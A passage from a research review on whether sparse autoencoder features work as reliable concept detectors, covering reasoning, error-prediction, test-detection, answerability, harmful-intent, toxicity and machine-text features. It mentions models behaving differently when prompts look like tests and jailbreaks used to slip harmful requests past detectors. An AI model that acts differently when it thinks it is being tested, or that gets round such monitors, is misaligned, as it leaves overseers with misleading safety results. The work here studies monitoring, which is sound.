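The top 100 features for each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset became the candidates. Their average $d$ ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, and by convention 0.8 is a large effect. At each of the six Gemma 3 layers, the top-100 lists from the two reasoning datasets shared only 11 to 32 features, which would be surprising if the candidates represented reasoning in general.

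For one layer of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, the researchers also ranked features by how many times more often they fired on reasoning text than on other text. Unlike Cohen's $d$, this score is the ratio $r/f$ that determines purity, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. Features also had to meet minimums for Cohen's $d$ and AUROC. Like the AUROC-ranked features mentioned earlier, these candidates had an average AUROC of only 0.667, so they were far from perfect detectors of reasoning even before the tests for cues.

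### Adding cue words to ordinary text

Ma and colleagues tested whether cues alone could activate a candidate feature. They found the tokens on which it fired most strongly in the reasoning texts and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, or inserting a short phrase. For each feature, they compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones and kept the result from the method with the largest effect.

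They counted an increase of at least 0.8 in Cohen's $d$ as a large effect, 0.5 to 0.8 as medium and 0.2 to 0.5 as small. They called features below 0.2 "context-dependent". The ranges below cover the different layers and reasoning datasets:

| Model | Features with a large effect | Features with any effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 23–54% | 45–83% |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 39–66% | 72–90% |
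| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25–46% | 59–77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26–37% | 67–83% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6–8% | 43–46% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1–2% | 43–56% |

The paper's headline figure of 45 to 90 percent covers the first three models and includes small effects. With a $d$ of 0.2, two bell-shaped distributions overlap by about 92 percent. Many of these features therefore responded only slightly to the inserted tokens. In the two Gemma 2 models, hardly any feature had a large response. The ranking closest to purity was no better than the others at avoiding cues, since 96 of its 100 features responded to inserted tokens, 65 of them strongly.

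Picking the best of eight methods biases the effect sizes upward, but chance can't explain much of the result. With 500 texts in each group, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.06, so even the cutoff for a small effect is more than three standard errors from zero.

The activation levels give a better sense of how much the tokens mattered. At layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, on the maths dataset, the candidates' mean activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after the tokens were inserted and 558 on reasoning text. Inserting the tokens closed 94 percent of the gap between the means for ordinary and reasoning text. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so it closed only 36 percent of the gap between the medians. A few strongly activated cases seem to account for most of the rise in the mean.

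A response to inserted tokens doesn't prove that a feature represents only those tokens. "Wait" or "therefore" might be reasonable evidence that an argument is beginning, so a real reasoning feature could respond a little. The comparison also used unaltered text rather than text with random words inserted, so some of the effect might come from inserting any words at all. These objections apply mainly to the small effects. If three words make a feature respond to ordinary text about as strongly as it does to reasoning, its activation is poor evidence of reasoning.

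### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Features that didn't respond to inserted tokens might still depend on a longer phrase or a style of writing. To check, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a feature's strongest examples and asked it to guess what pattern the feature detected. Gemini then wrote some texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and others that paraphrased the original reasoning without the pattern.

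A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature at more than half the feature's maximum activation on the reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5 percent of that maximum. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round and stopped after finding three valid cases of each, or after ten rounds.

Ma and colleagues tested 248 context-dependent features from the main experiments in this way. Gemini classified none of them as a genuine reasoning feature, with high confidence for 236. It also found no genuine reasoning features among 117 features from the other three models.

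Feature 14872 in Gemma-3-4B-Instruct is a typical case. It fired strongly on a passage about dividing 17 sweets between two children, which included the phrases "I need to consider" and "I should". It also fired on instructions for building furniture that contained "I first need to determine which board is the bottom piece". But it didn't fire on an impersonal version of the arithmetic ("17 over 2 makes 8, leaving 1 behind"). Gemini's interpretation was that the feature detects people describing their own next steps.

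Another feature in the same SAE responded to words such as "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step text. It fired on reasoning that split a calculation into parts, but also on advice about wrapping plates one at a time.

The result of zero out of 248 is less damning than it sounds. Someone working out which board goes at the bottom of a bookcase is arguably reasoning, so the feature may have fired correctly on this "false positive". Some paraphrases also seem to have lost the reasoning. In one, a writer's account of deciding which recent AI developments to discuss became a plain statement that generative AI is advancing quickly. Gemini wrote the texts and made the final classification, so how it distinguishes reasoning from other text affected both.

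The search was also adversarial, so three failures in up to 50 attempts show that a feature can fail, but not how often it would fail on texts that people actually write. A good dense probe might fail the same test. Without a known reasoning feature to compare with, we can't tell how often the procedure would reject a genuine one. The paraphrases are still useful because they show which change stops a feature from firing. For feature 14872, that was a change of style rather than of arithmetic.

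A small steering experiment adds little. The researchers steered Gemma-3-12B-Instruct with each of the three top-ranked features from one layer, at twice the feature's highest natural strength. They then measured accuracy on AIME, a set of competition maths problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
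| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Ma and colleagues describe the changes as modest, although two of the drops on GPQA are large. None of the features improved accuracy. But steering strongly along almost any direction can damage a model's output, and they tried only one strength, so the drops don't show what the features represent. They also say steering isn't a reliable way to tell whether a feature encodes reasoning.

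### Features that predict wrong answers

Researchers can rearrange a multiple-choice question without changing its content, which makes it easier to separate a concept from its format. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) used such rearrangements to examine SAE features that predict when a model will answer incorrectly. They tested the 1B and 4B instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models on eight datasets, with three prompt templates and four answer orderings.

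For each feature, they calculated four scores that measure its dependence on something other than the question's content:

| Control | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Answer letter | The feature's activation depends on which letter is correct, for the same question and template. |
| Prompt template | Its activation depends on the template, for the same question and answer order. |
| Answer order | Much of its variation remains when the question and template stay the same. |
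| Text | Its activation is associated with text length, topic or wording. |

They converted each score to a percentile among the features tested in the same setting. A feature's artifact risk is the highest of its four percentiles. A risk of 0.90 means that the feature ranks above 90 percent of the others on at least one control, not that it has a 90 percent chance of being an artifact. They rejected features with a risk above 0.80.

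They then applied this test to features chosen by an adapted version of HalluSAE, a method for detecting false statements by language models. It selects features on the final token of the prompt, just before the model answers, and scores them by how active they are and how much their direction favours the correct answer's letter over the strongest wrong one. A classifier then uses 100 of these features to predict whether the model's answer will be wrong. Across all the classifiers, 711 features had a non-zero weight, and 679 of them (95.5 percent) exceeded the risk threshold in every setting where the classifier used them.

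One likely reason is that the method gives higher scores to features that affect the choice between letters. A feature that only promotes the letter A can score well, and its activation may depend heavily on the format and order of the answers. The method also has no step to remove such features.

The 95.5 percent needs a baseline, though, because the measure is relative. By construction, about 20 percent of features exceed 0.80 on any one control. If the four controls were unrelated, 59 percent of features would exceed 0.80 on at least one ($1 - 0.8^4$), even if no feature had much to do with format.

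Firing rates may raise the figure further. In the intervention tests, the median HalluSAE feature fired on 58 percent of prompts, compared with about 0.13 percent for random features. A template can explain almost none of the variation in a feature that is zero on nearly every prompt. On some of the controls, these rarely active features fill the lower percentiles, so frequently active features rank higher. Some of the 679 features may therefore have failed because they fire often, not because they mainly represent format.

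### A held-out score close to that of random features

On held-out questions, the HalluSAE classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.775. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also built classifiers from 100 randomly chosen active features, repeating the draw ten times for each combination of dataset, model and SAE width. The random-feature classifiers averaged 0.761, so they achieved about 95 percent of the HalluSAE classifiers' improvement over guessing (0.261 of 0.275).

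The 0.775 score shows that SAE activations can help predict errors on new questions. It provides almost no evidence that the selected features are specially connected to errors, because nearly any 100 active features would have done about as well. Someone who saw only that score could easily conclude that the method had found "hallucination features".

The random features' success has at least two possible explanations. The model's uncertainty might affect activations so widely that any large group of features picks up some of it, which would be a real signal but not one specific to the chosen features. Alternatively, the features might respond to cues that make questions harder, such as answer length or the style of a particular dataset. The researchers split the data by question, so no question was in both the selection and held-out sets, but both sets used the same templates, answer orders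 and datasets. A cue from any of these would work equally well on both sets.

Changing the features' activations didn't reveal a mechanism for errors either. Nourbakhsh and colleagues measured the margin between the model's scores for the correct letter and the strongest wrong one. Interventions on HalluSAE features moved this margin by 1.76 on average, compared with 0.24 for random features at the same position. But they corrected only 0.33 percent of the wrong answers, about the same as the 0.35 percent for random features. Features can thus strongly affect the choice of letter without making the model more accurate.

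When the researchers changed features on the tokens of the question and its answer options, features that had passed the artifact filter corrected 0.19 percent of wrong answers, against 0.06 percent for random features. But each pairing of a feature with a prompt received five interventions, so one pairing could count as up to five corrections. The rates are nearly the same if each pairing counts only once, with corrections in 14 of 8,256 pairings for the filtered features and 8 of 5,709 for the random ones. These results are therefore only weak evidence that filtering out surface cues leaves better features.

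### Features that separate tests from real use

Some language models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, which could make safety tests misleading. A feature that detects tests would help researchers study this, but test prompts often have a distinctive format, and a feature might respond to that format instead. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for test-detecting features in Gemma-3-1B-Instruct as a small exploratory part of *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, a study of 37 models.

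One direction separated test prompts from deployment prompts, which resemble real use, but no SAE feature matched it closely. The highest cosine similarity was 0.198, and the closest features corresponded to digits, capital letters and fragments of various scripts. Most of the features whose average activation differed most between the two kinds of prompt also seemed to represent formatting. The one exception, feature 15800, had top tokens that meant "statement" in several languages.

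The researchers used a dataset that includes both kinds of prompt in both benchmark and casual formats. They report the average activations of three features that were more active on test prompts overall. There are two sets of deployment prompts in each format:

| Prompts | Feature 134 | Feature 547 | Feature 15800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format, test | 34.9 | 1.6 | 12.3 |
| Benchmark format, deployment | 27.7 and 33.3 | 1.0 and 2.7 | 1.5 and 1.7 |
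| Casual format, test | 49.3 | 44.6 | 0.04 |
| Casual format, deployment | 37.1 and 44.1 | 46.6 and 13.8 | 1.1 and 1.0 |

Feature 547 looked like a test feature because its average activation over the whole dataset was 23.1 on test prompts and 15.9 on deployment prompts. The table shows that it mostly responds to casual prompts. Among casual prompts, its average activation was slightly lower on test prompts than on one deployment set and much higher than on the other.

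Feature 15800 is more misleading because it would look like a good test detector if the selection set contained only benchmark-style prompts. On those prompts, its average activation was about seven times as high on tests as on non-tests, and a random split would confirm the pattern. But it barely activated on tests in a casual format. Feature 134 activated more on tests in both formats, as a real test feature should, but the differences were small and it was strongly active on everything.

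Dense probes gave more encouraging results. Nayan and colleagues trained one on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's activations for the original prompts, then tested it on rewritten versions of held-out prompts. Its AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, even though the model's accuracy at identifying tests fell from 57.5 percent to as low as 33.8 percent. They conclude that the rewrites affect the model's answers but not its internal representation of being tested.

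That conclusion may be too strong. Some of the rewrites only add instructions before or after the original question, so the probe can still use any cue in the question itself. On the dataset that crosses format with purpose, simpler probes for ten Gemma models reached AUROCs of only 0.63 to 0.75 at each model's best layer. Choosing the best layer inflates these figures somewhat. They still suggest that the models contain some information about tests beyond the format, although much less than 0.98 would imply.

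### Is the label wrong, or the feature?

A defender of SAEs could reply that these features are accurate and only their labels are wrong. Feature 14872 may represent first-person planning very well but be mislabeled as "reasoning". Ma and colleagues partly agree, since they regard an argument's wording as a genuine part of how a model expresses reasoning. They also don't rule out features that respond to a mixture of cues and reasoning, or reasoning that a model spreads across many features.

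The model itself may even rely on the surface cue. When Nayan and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to identify tests, it was right on more than 90 percent of benchmark-style test prompts but almost never on benchmark-style deployment prompts, so it was evidently judging by format. A feature that represents benchmark formatting would explain this model's answers better than one that represents real tests. Rejecting the formatting feature because it doesn't match the human concept would discard the correct explanation.

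This defence works when the aim is to understand the model, but a new label needs its own evidence. "First-person planning" came from the same examples that refuted "reasoning", so it is almost bound to fit them. It should also predict the feature's activations on new texts, including third-person plans and first-person stories without a plan. Even if the new label is accurate, showing that the model uses the feature requires an intervention, because a feature can respond to a format that has no effect on the answer.

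The reply is much less helpful to someone who wants a detector. A monitor for harmful intent that responds to rude wording will miss polite requests for harmful help and flag rude but harmless ones. Changing the label to "rude wording" would explain these errors but not prevent them. The feature did have high purity on the selection set, but that purity depended on how often rudeness and harmful intent occurred together there.

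## Do features that work on one dataset work on another?

Some features work on new datasets, but a feature's score on the dataset used to choose it doesn't reliably predict whether it will. One feature identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English sentences but did only a little better than guessing on French translations. Toxicity features chosen on English text, however, worked well in Russian without adjustment. Dense probes usually beat SAE features on the original dataset and often beat them on new ones, though they sometimes fail badly too.

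Chance probably explains little of these results, since the researchers mostly chose features using about a thousand examples or more. The new data differ from the old in topic, language or format, and a feature can depend on any of these.

### Can the model answer the question?

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, researchers looked for features that represent answerability, or whether a model has the information it needs to answer a question. They used an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model and two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, on layers 20 and 31. To choose features, they used 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a collection of short passages with questions about them. Half of the questions could be answered from their passage.

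For each feature, they fitted a slope and an intercept that predicted answerability from the feature's value on the last token, and they ranked the features by accuracy. They then applied the best ones, with the same slopes and intercepts, to other datasets:

| Dataset | Examples | Why some questions are unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (new questions) | 1,800 | The passage doesn't contain the answer. |
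| IDK | 484 | The passage, often a single sentence, doesn't contain the answer. |
| BoolQ | 2,000 | The passage belongs to a different, similar yes-or-no question. |
| Equations | 2,000 | The last equation uses a variable with no given value. |
| Celebrities | 600 | The question asks the age of someone with a randomly generated name. |

On SQuAD, the best features at layer 31 had an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with 0.9 for dense probes. The best of this many features would reach only about 0.55 by chance, so these features carried some information about answerability. Their purity is harder to judge, because an accuracy of 0.8 on a balanced set is compatible with any purity from 71 to 100 percent, depending on how the errors divide between misses and false alarms.

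Results on the other datasets varied widely. At layer 31, several features and the dense probe did well on the equations, and a few features matched the dense probe on IDK. Some features did well on the celebrity questions, where the dense probe did badly. The features did badly on BoolQ. Layer 20 was worse overall. Only one of its top features beat guessing on the celebrity questions, and the dense probe also did poorly there.

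Accuracy on SQuAD did not reliably predict which features would transfer to other datasets. At layer 31, the three most accurate features also transferred best, but elsewhere this held only for the top feature. The researchers also tried groups of up to five features. Larger groups were more accurate on SQuAD but no better on the other datasets than the best single feature.

The researchers found better features by searching each dataset separately, with at least one above 0.8 accuracy for every dataset. At layer 20, the good features for BoolQ, equations and celebrities differed from the ones the SQuAD search had found. The researchers conclude that the standard search method is at fault.

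That may overrate the SAEs. A feature for famous people would do well on the celebrity questions even if it had nothing to do with answerability, and a feature for undefined variables would do well on the equations. Finding a good feature for each dataset doesn't show that any one feature represents what the datasets have in common. The model may represent a missing fact, an undefined variable and an unknown name differently.

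Some of the failures might also come from keeping the slope and intercept fixed. Suppose a feature has a value of 10 on answerable questions and 2 on unanswerable ones, and the cutoff is 6. If the values in another dataset are 5 and 1, the feature still separates the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1 in both datasets, but every question in the second dataset falls below the cutoff and accuracy drops to 50 percent. The researchers report accuracy, which doesn't distinguish a feature whose scale has changed from one that no longer tracks the concept.

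Neither the features nor the dense probe was sensitive to five rephrasings of the SQuAD prompt, such as replacing "passage" and "question" with "excerpt" and "inquiry". A feature tested only on reworded prompts would therefore have seemed robust.

The researchers trained ten dense probes on different random samples of SQuAD. All did well on SQuAD, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely. When the researchers trained on BoolQ instead, both features and probes often did considerably worse, perhaps because BoolQ has only one kind of unanswerable question.

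### Harmful requests and new jailbreaks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar data, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features would have less opportunity than a dense probe to learn irrelevant patterns. They tested this by detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma-2-9B-IT. Many of the prompts contained a jailbreak, which is text meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse.

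They also made hard negatives by wrapping harmful requests in harmless tasks, such as counting the words in the request. The shifted data had different sources, jailbreaks and wrappers:

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that merely look harmful, and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | four, including role-play and an adversarial suffix | two others |
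| Harmless tasks | count the words; ignore one instruction in a list | repeat the text in capitals; list synonyms |
| Examples | 4,046 for training, 1,014 held out | 3,850 |

The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and held-out examples and 0.999 on the shifted data. So the model's activations contain enough information to detect harmful intent even with jailbreaks that were not in the probe's training data.

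Single SAE features did much worse and couldn't even fit the training set. Anyone who checked them on the selection set would have rejected them, so they aren't examples of features that looked good and then failed.

The only case of that kind in these experiments is a k-sparse probe with about 20 features, which classified the training and held-out examples almost perfectly but did distinctly worse on the shifted data. The probe combines a group of features using learned weights, so its result doesn't show that a single pure feature would fail in the same way. The number 20 is approximate, because the detailed results show that probes with five or more features already came close to the dense probe.

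Smith and colleagues suspected that the SAEs were part of the problem. The *Gemma Scope* SAEs for this model had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own replies. So the team tried training new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuning the old ones on it. Both methods closed roughly half the gap to the dense probe. In some cases, the best single feature from a fine-tuned SAE came close to the dense probe, even on the shifted data. Adding the harmful-intent prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

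Another experiment shows that the SAEs lost information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation vector and compared them with probes on the original vectors. The table gives the loss in performance, presumably in AUROC:

| | Training | Held-out | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
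| Fine-tuned SAE | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

For the original SAE, the loss was about 27 times as large on the shifted data as on the held-out data. The SAE would have appeared to keep nearly everything relevant if it had been tested only on more prompts from the original sources.

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the poor transfer. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or it may be one that these SAEs represent badly. The dictionary may also lack some of the necessary directions. Or it may represent accidental patterns in the training prompts just as well as it represents harm, in which case training a sparse probe wouldn't favor the right features. The experiments don't settle which explanation is correct.

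Inspecting SAE features helped the team clean the data used for the dense probe. In an early version of the dataset, all the questions came from Alpaca, so a feature that seemed to respond to question marks was one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the main experiments. Otherwise the dense probe would presumably have used them too and transferred less well. The team thinks it could have found the differences by other means, but inspecting SAE features made it easier.

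### Do SAE features add anything to simpler methods?

The harmful-intent experiments cover a single concept, so they can't show whether SAE features do better on other concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with simpler methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines and basketball players. They ran the main experiments on Gemma-2-9B and repeated several on Llama-3.1-8B, with similar results. Their SAE probes were mostly k-sparse probes with 16 or 128 features, and the simpler methods included logistic regression on the full activation vector, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

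They used a strict rule, called the quiver of arrows, to decide whether SAEs had helped. For each task, they picked the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data. They did this once with only the simpler methods and again with SAE probes added. The difference between the two test scores is the gain from adding SAE probes.

Suppose the best simple method scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.90 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.93 and 0.88. The rule selects the SAE probe because its validation score is higher, and the result is a loss of 0.02 on test data. If the SAE probe had instead scored 0.90 on validation data and 0.95 on test data, the rule would have selected the simple method, and the result would have been no gain.

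With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the rule chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then tried harder conditions:

| Condition | Range tested | Comparison | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | quiver of arrows | no gain |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 percent positives | quiver of arrows | no gain |
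| Label noise | up to half the training labels flipped | SAE probe against logistic regression | no gain |
| Shifted data | eight tasks, 300 new examples each | SAE probe against logistic regression | SAE probe worse |

The quiver rule was not used for label noise or shifted data. Flipped labels in a validation set raise the scores of methods that predict the wrong answers, and validation data from the original source gives little information about how well a method will work on a new source.

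One of the results with bad labels favours SAEs. CoLA is a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, and about a quarter of its labels disagreed with the majority vote of three large language models. Kantamneni and colleagues trained several classifiers on the original labels and scored them against the majority vote. All had about the same overall accuracy, but on the sentences with disputed labels, a single SAE feature that fires on ungrammatical text did better than a 128-feature SAE probe, which did considerably better than logistic regression. A one-feature classifier has almost no capacity to learn the annotators' mistakes, which may be why it repeated fewer of them.

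### The "living room" feature

Eight tasks had shifted data. In three, the researchers changed the language. For example, one task was to detect the phrase "living room", and its shifted set consisted of French translations. In three others, they altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The last two used harder versions of existing language tests.

Feature 122774 had an AUROC of 0.999 on English test sentences but only 0.64 on the French sentences. The English AUROC is so high that some threshold must capture at least 95 percent of positives and at most 5 percent of negatives. When the researchers translated "living room" into 15 languages, the feature was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and it didn't fire on the French one.

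This single feature looked excellent and then failed, and the English test would not have revealed its limit.

Kantamneni and colleagues also give English and French scores for the eight features with the largest difference in average activation between the two classes. The English scores here come from validation data, and the labels are shortened:

| Label | AUROC in English | AUROC in French |
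|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours (122774) | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Technical terms in computing and engineering | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Indoor settings and times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Places in a house, such as the kitchen | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Numbers, dates and measurements | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Laboratory equipment | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Rooms and enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Travel and tourist attractions | 0.67 | 0.45 |

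The English score hardly predicts the French one. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero with only eight features. The second-best feature in English was the worst in French, and the best in French, a laboratory equipment feature, ranked sixth in English. With 300 French examples, each score in the last column is uncertain by about 0.03, so the exact order isn't meaningful. But sampling error can't explain why a feature with an AUROC of 0.92 in English did no better than chance in French.

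### Toxicity features in 13 languages

A feature can still work when the language changes. *Qwen-Scope* provides a stricter test of transfer than most because its toxicity detector uses the same English features and the same threshold of zero in other languages, with nothing refitted.

The detector's F1 on held-out English text is above 0.90, so its purity and recall must both be at least 82 percent. Half of the test texts are toxic, so a detector that called every text toxic would have an F1 of 0.67.

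The features transferred better to Russian and French than to Arabic, Chinese or Amharic. When the team searched for toxicity features separately in each language, related languages, particularly the European ones, shared more of their ten best features than distant languages did, which may explain the difference in transfer. The overlap was greatest in the model's middle layers. These results suggest that some features respond to meaning that the model represents in the same way across languages, while others respond to the vocabulary of one language or a few related ones.

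The English features transferred better and more consistently in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen3-1.7B, and the larger model's features also overlapped somewhat more. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result fits the idea that larger models represent more of a concept independently of language.

The team also needed little data to find the toxicity features. A tenth of the original selection data still gave about 99 percent of the original F1, averaged over all 13 languages. Combining the best feature from each of several layers often improved the detector more for the harder languages. The team chose features in the same language as the test, so these results show that good features exist in those languages even where the English ones fail.

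The team chose the best layer for each language by test F1. Someone using the English features on a new language would need labelled examples in that language to make the same choice. They also didn't compare the detector with a dense probe, so a simpler method might have transferred better.

If the detector fires on 90 percent of toxic texts and 10 percent of clean ones, its purity is 90 percent on these balanced sets but would be about 8 percent on a set where only 1 percent of texts are toxic.

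### Text written by other language models

In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) found some features that work across many datasets and others that work on only one. They used Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B to distinguish human writing from text generated by language models. Their main dataset included scientific papers, Reddit posts, medical answers and student essays. The generators ranged from older models such as Flan and T0 to GPT-4o and Llama 3.

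One study summed each SAE feature's activation over all the tokens in a text, then used these sums to train XGBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, on one part of a dataset. The classifier did slightly worse on the other parts, including two that were entirely distinct, but on every part it did better with SAE features than with the model's average activations. At layer 16, it also beat the best previously published detector for this dataset.

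This is a success for SAE features on shifted data, although the comparison with the model's activations may favor them. Each split in a decision tree uses one number. That suits SAE features, which are supposed to represent separate concepts, but a concept in the original activations may be spread across many numbers. Logistic regression on the activations would have been a stronger baseline.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that the choice of baseline matters in this sort of comparison. On 60 of their tasks, SAE probes that used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text beat dense probes trained on the last token 19.6 percent of the time. When they added a dense probe that learned which tokens to attend to, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7 percent.

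Kuznetsov and colleagues also tested layer 16 features one at a time. Features 3608 and 4645 detected machine-generated text across many kinds of writing and most generators. Steering with 3608 made sentences more complex, and steering with 4645 made the presentation of claims more elaborate and assertive. Feature 8264, which the researchers associated with repeating ideas, detected text from GPT-3.5 and later GPT models almost perfectly.

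Other features worked mainly on one kind of writing:

| Feature | Works best on | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 12390 | scientific papers | overcomplicated syntax |
| 6513 | finance | excessive detail |
| 4560 | Reddit | speculative connections |
| 4773 | Wikipedia | invented facts |
| 14953 | medicine | inappropriate tone |

Even the general features did not work well on all text. Features 3608 and 4645 did worse than guessing on text from Flan and T0. The researchers think these older models write differently. Length may also contribute, since the older models wrote much shorter texts and a sum over fewer tokens tends to be smaller. However, when the researchers compared long and short human texts, neither feature was among the most sensitive to length. Essays and reviews were also hard, probably because the generators were told to write like a student or a customer.

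Transfer was also easier in these single-feature tests than in the toxicity or answerability experiments. The researchers seem to have fitted a new threshold for each kind of writing and each generator. Their results therefore show that the same feature can be useful across many kinds of writing and generators, but not that one threshold would work for all of them.

Public labels would not have helped anyone find the general features. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels for SAE features, associates feature 3608 with mathematical expressions and feature 4645 with keywords about diabetes, so someone looking for a feature that detects machine-written text would have skipped both.

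### Would a perfect SAE do better?

The DeepMind team cited its harmful-intent results as one reason for putting less work into SAEs. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment didn't really test whether SAEs find the right concepts. He argued that a sparse probe on SAE features might not generalise much better than a dense probe, even if the SAE split a model's activations perfectly into understandable features and left nothing out.

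Marks argues that the experiment also assumes that a classifier generalises better when it uses only a few sensible concepts, which might be false even with a perfect SAE. Suppose a model has separate features for 30 kinds of harm and the training prompts cover ten of them. A probe that uses those ten features will be perfect on the training data but miss the other 20 kinds, while a dense probe might pick up something that all 30 have in common. Marks therefore thinks the result is evidence about the limits of interpretability in general rather than of SAEs in particular.

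Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that his change of mind didn't rest on this experiment alone. SAEs had also failed at other practical tasks, and researchers had found problems such as absorption and low sensitivity. The few successes seemed niche or contrived to him, apart from uses in discovery. He also argued that SAEs should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy with SAE probes slightly worse than dense ones, but a large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model or because the SAEs were poor.

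Marks agreed that many of these were reasonable grounds for doubt, especially for people who had hoped for a complete and accurate decomposition. But he pointed out that a dense probe used only as a classifier doesn't explain anything about the model. If it works well, that is a reason to think the task doesn't need interpretability.

Marks's objection holds for a perfect SAE, but these SAEs were far from perfect. In the reconstruction experiment, a probe on the original SAE's reconstructions lost 0.048 on the shifted data, whereas a complete decomposition would have lost nothing. At least some of the poor transfer therefore comes from the SAEs. Whatever the cause, poor transfer is a problem for anyone who wants to use a feature as a detector.

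Marks suggested that a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones a probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, with language models in place of people. For three of the tasks with shifted data, one model labeled the top eight features, and another, given a description of how the new data would differ, ranked them by relevance. The researchers then built probes from only the features ranked most relevant.

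Using only the most relevant feature instead of eight raised the probe's AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for logical entailment. On the third task, recognising politicians, it lowered AUROC, apparently by 0.077. The gains were small compared with the drop from the original data to the shifted data. For "living room", the ranking put feature 122774 first. Its label made it a sensible choice, but it doesn't fire on the French phrase.

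## Do other single-number scores predict better than purity?

Some scores predict held-out performance better than purity, mainly those that fall when a feature misses cases of its concept. Auto-interpretability scores, the most common alternative to purity, mostly measure whether the texts on which a feature fires share something. Purity measures nearly the same thing, so a feature can score well on both and still miss most cases of its concept. The held-out accuracy of a classifier that uses only that feature is more informative, because each missed case lowers it. Many other scores apply to a whole SAE rather than one feature, and some are too noisy or misleading even for evaluating a whole SAE.

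### Auto-interpretability is mostly about purity

Cunningham and colleagues computed their auto-interpretability scores by simulation, in which a language model uses a feature's label to predict its activations. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, tested two methods in 2024 that take less. In detection, a language model uses the label to pick out the passages on which the feature should fire. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are highlighted, and the model predicts whether those are the tokens on which the feature fires. The average of the two scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score.

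EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, and any test that includes a firing after "won't" will show this. The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but a test can show this only if it includes a passage that contains "stop" and doesn't activate the feature. Suppose one passage in 200 is like that. The detection test uses 20 random passages that don't activate the feature, and 90 percent of the time none of them will contain "stop".

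The group calls this a bias towards recall, meaning the label's recall as a predictor of firings, which is the share of firings that fit the label. If we treat the feature as a detector of whatever the label describes, that share is the feature's purity, so the bias is towards purity.

Suppose a test has equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, and the language model applies the label perfectly. If $m$ is the share of non-activating passages that fit the label, then

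$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{purity} + (1 - m)}{2}$$

The feature's recall affects only $m$. If 1 percent of passages contain the concept, and a feature with no false alarms fires on all of them, the accuracy is 100 percent. If the feature fires on only a tenth of them, $m$ is 0.9 percent and the accuracy only drops to 99.55 percent.

Harder negatives would make $m$ larger. EleutherAI tried using passages that activate features with similar decoder directions as negatives. It also tried generation scoring, in which a language model writes ten passages from the label and the score is how many of them activate the feature. For many labels, the model failed to write passages that activated the feature. Generation scoring does account for missed cases. So does the sensitivity test of Tian and colleagues, which may be why they found only a weak correlation between sensitivity and auto-interpretability.

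Auto-interpretability scores can also disagree with each other. When the labels came from random samples of a feature's firings, detection and fuzzing scores did not correlate across features. The scoring model was very bad at spotting wrongly highlighted tokens in the fuzzing test, even though those tokens were random.

### Odd one out

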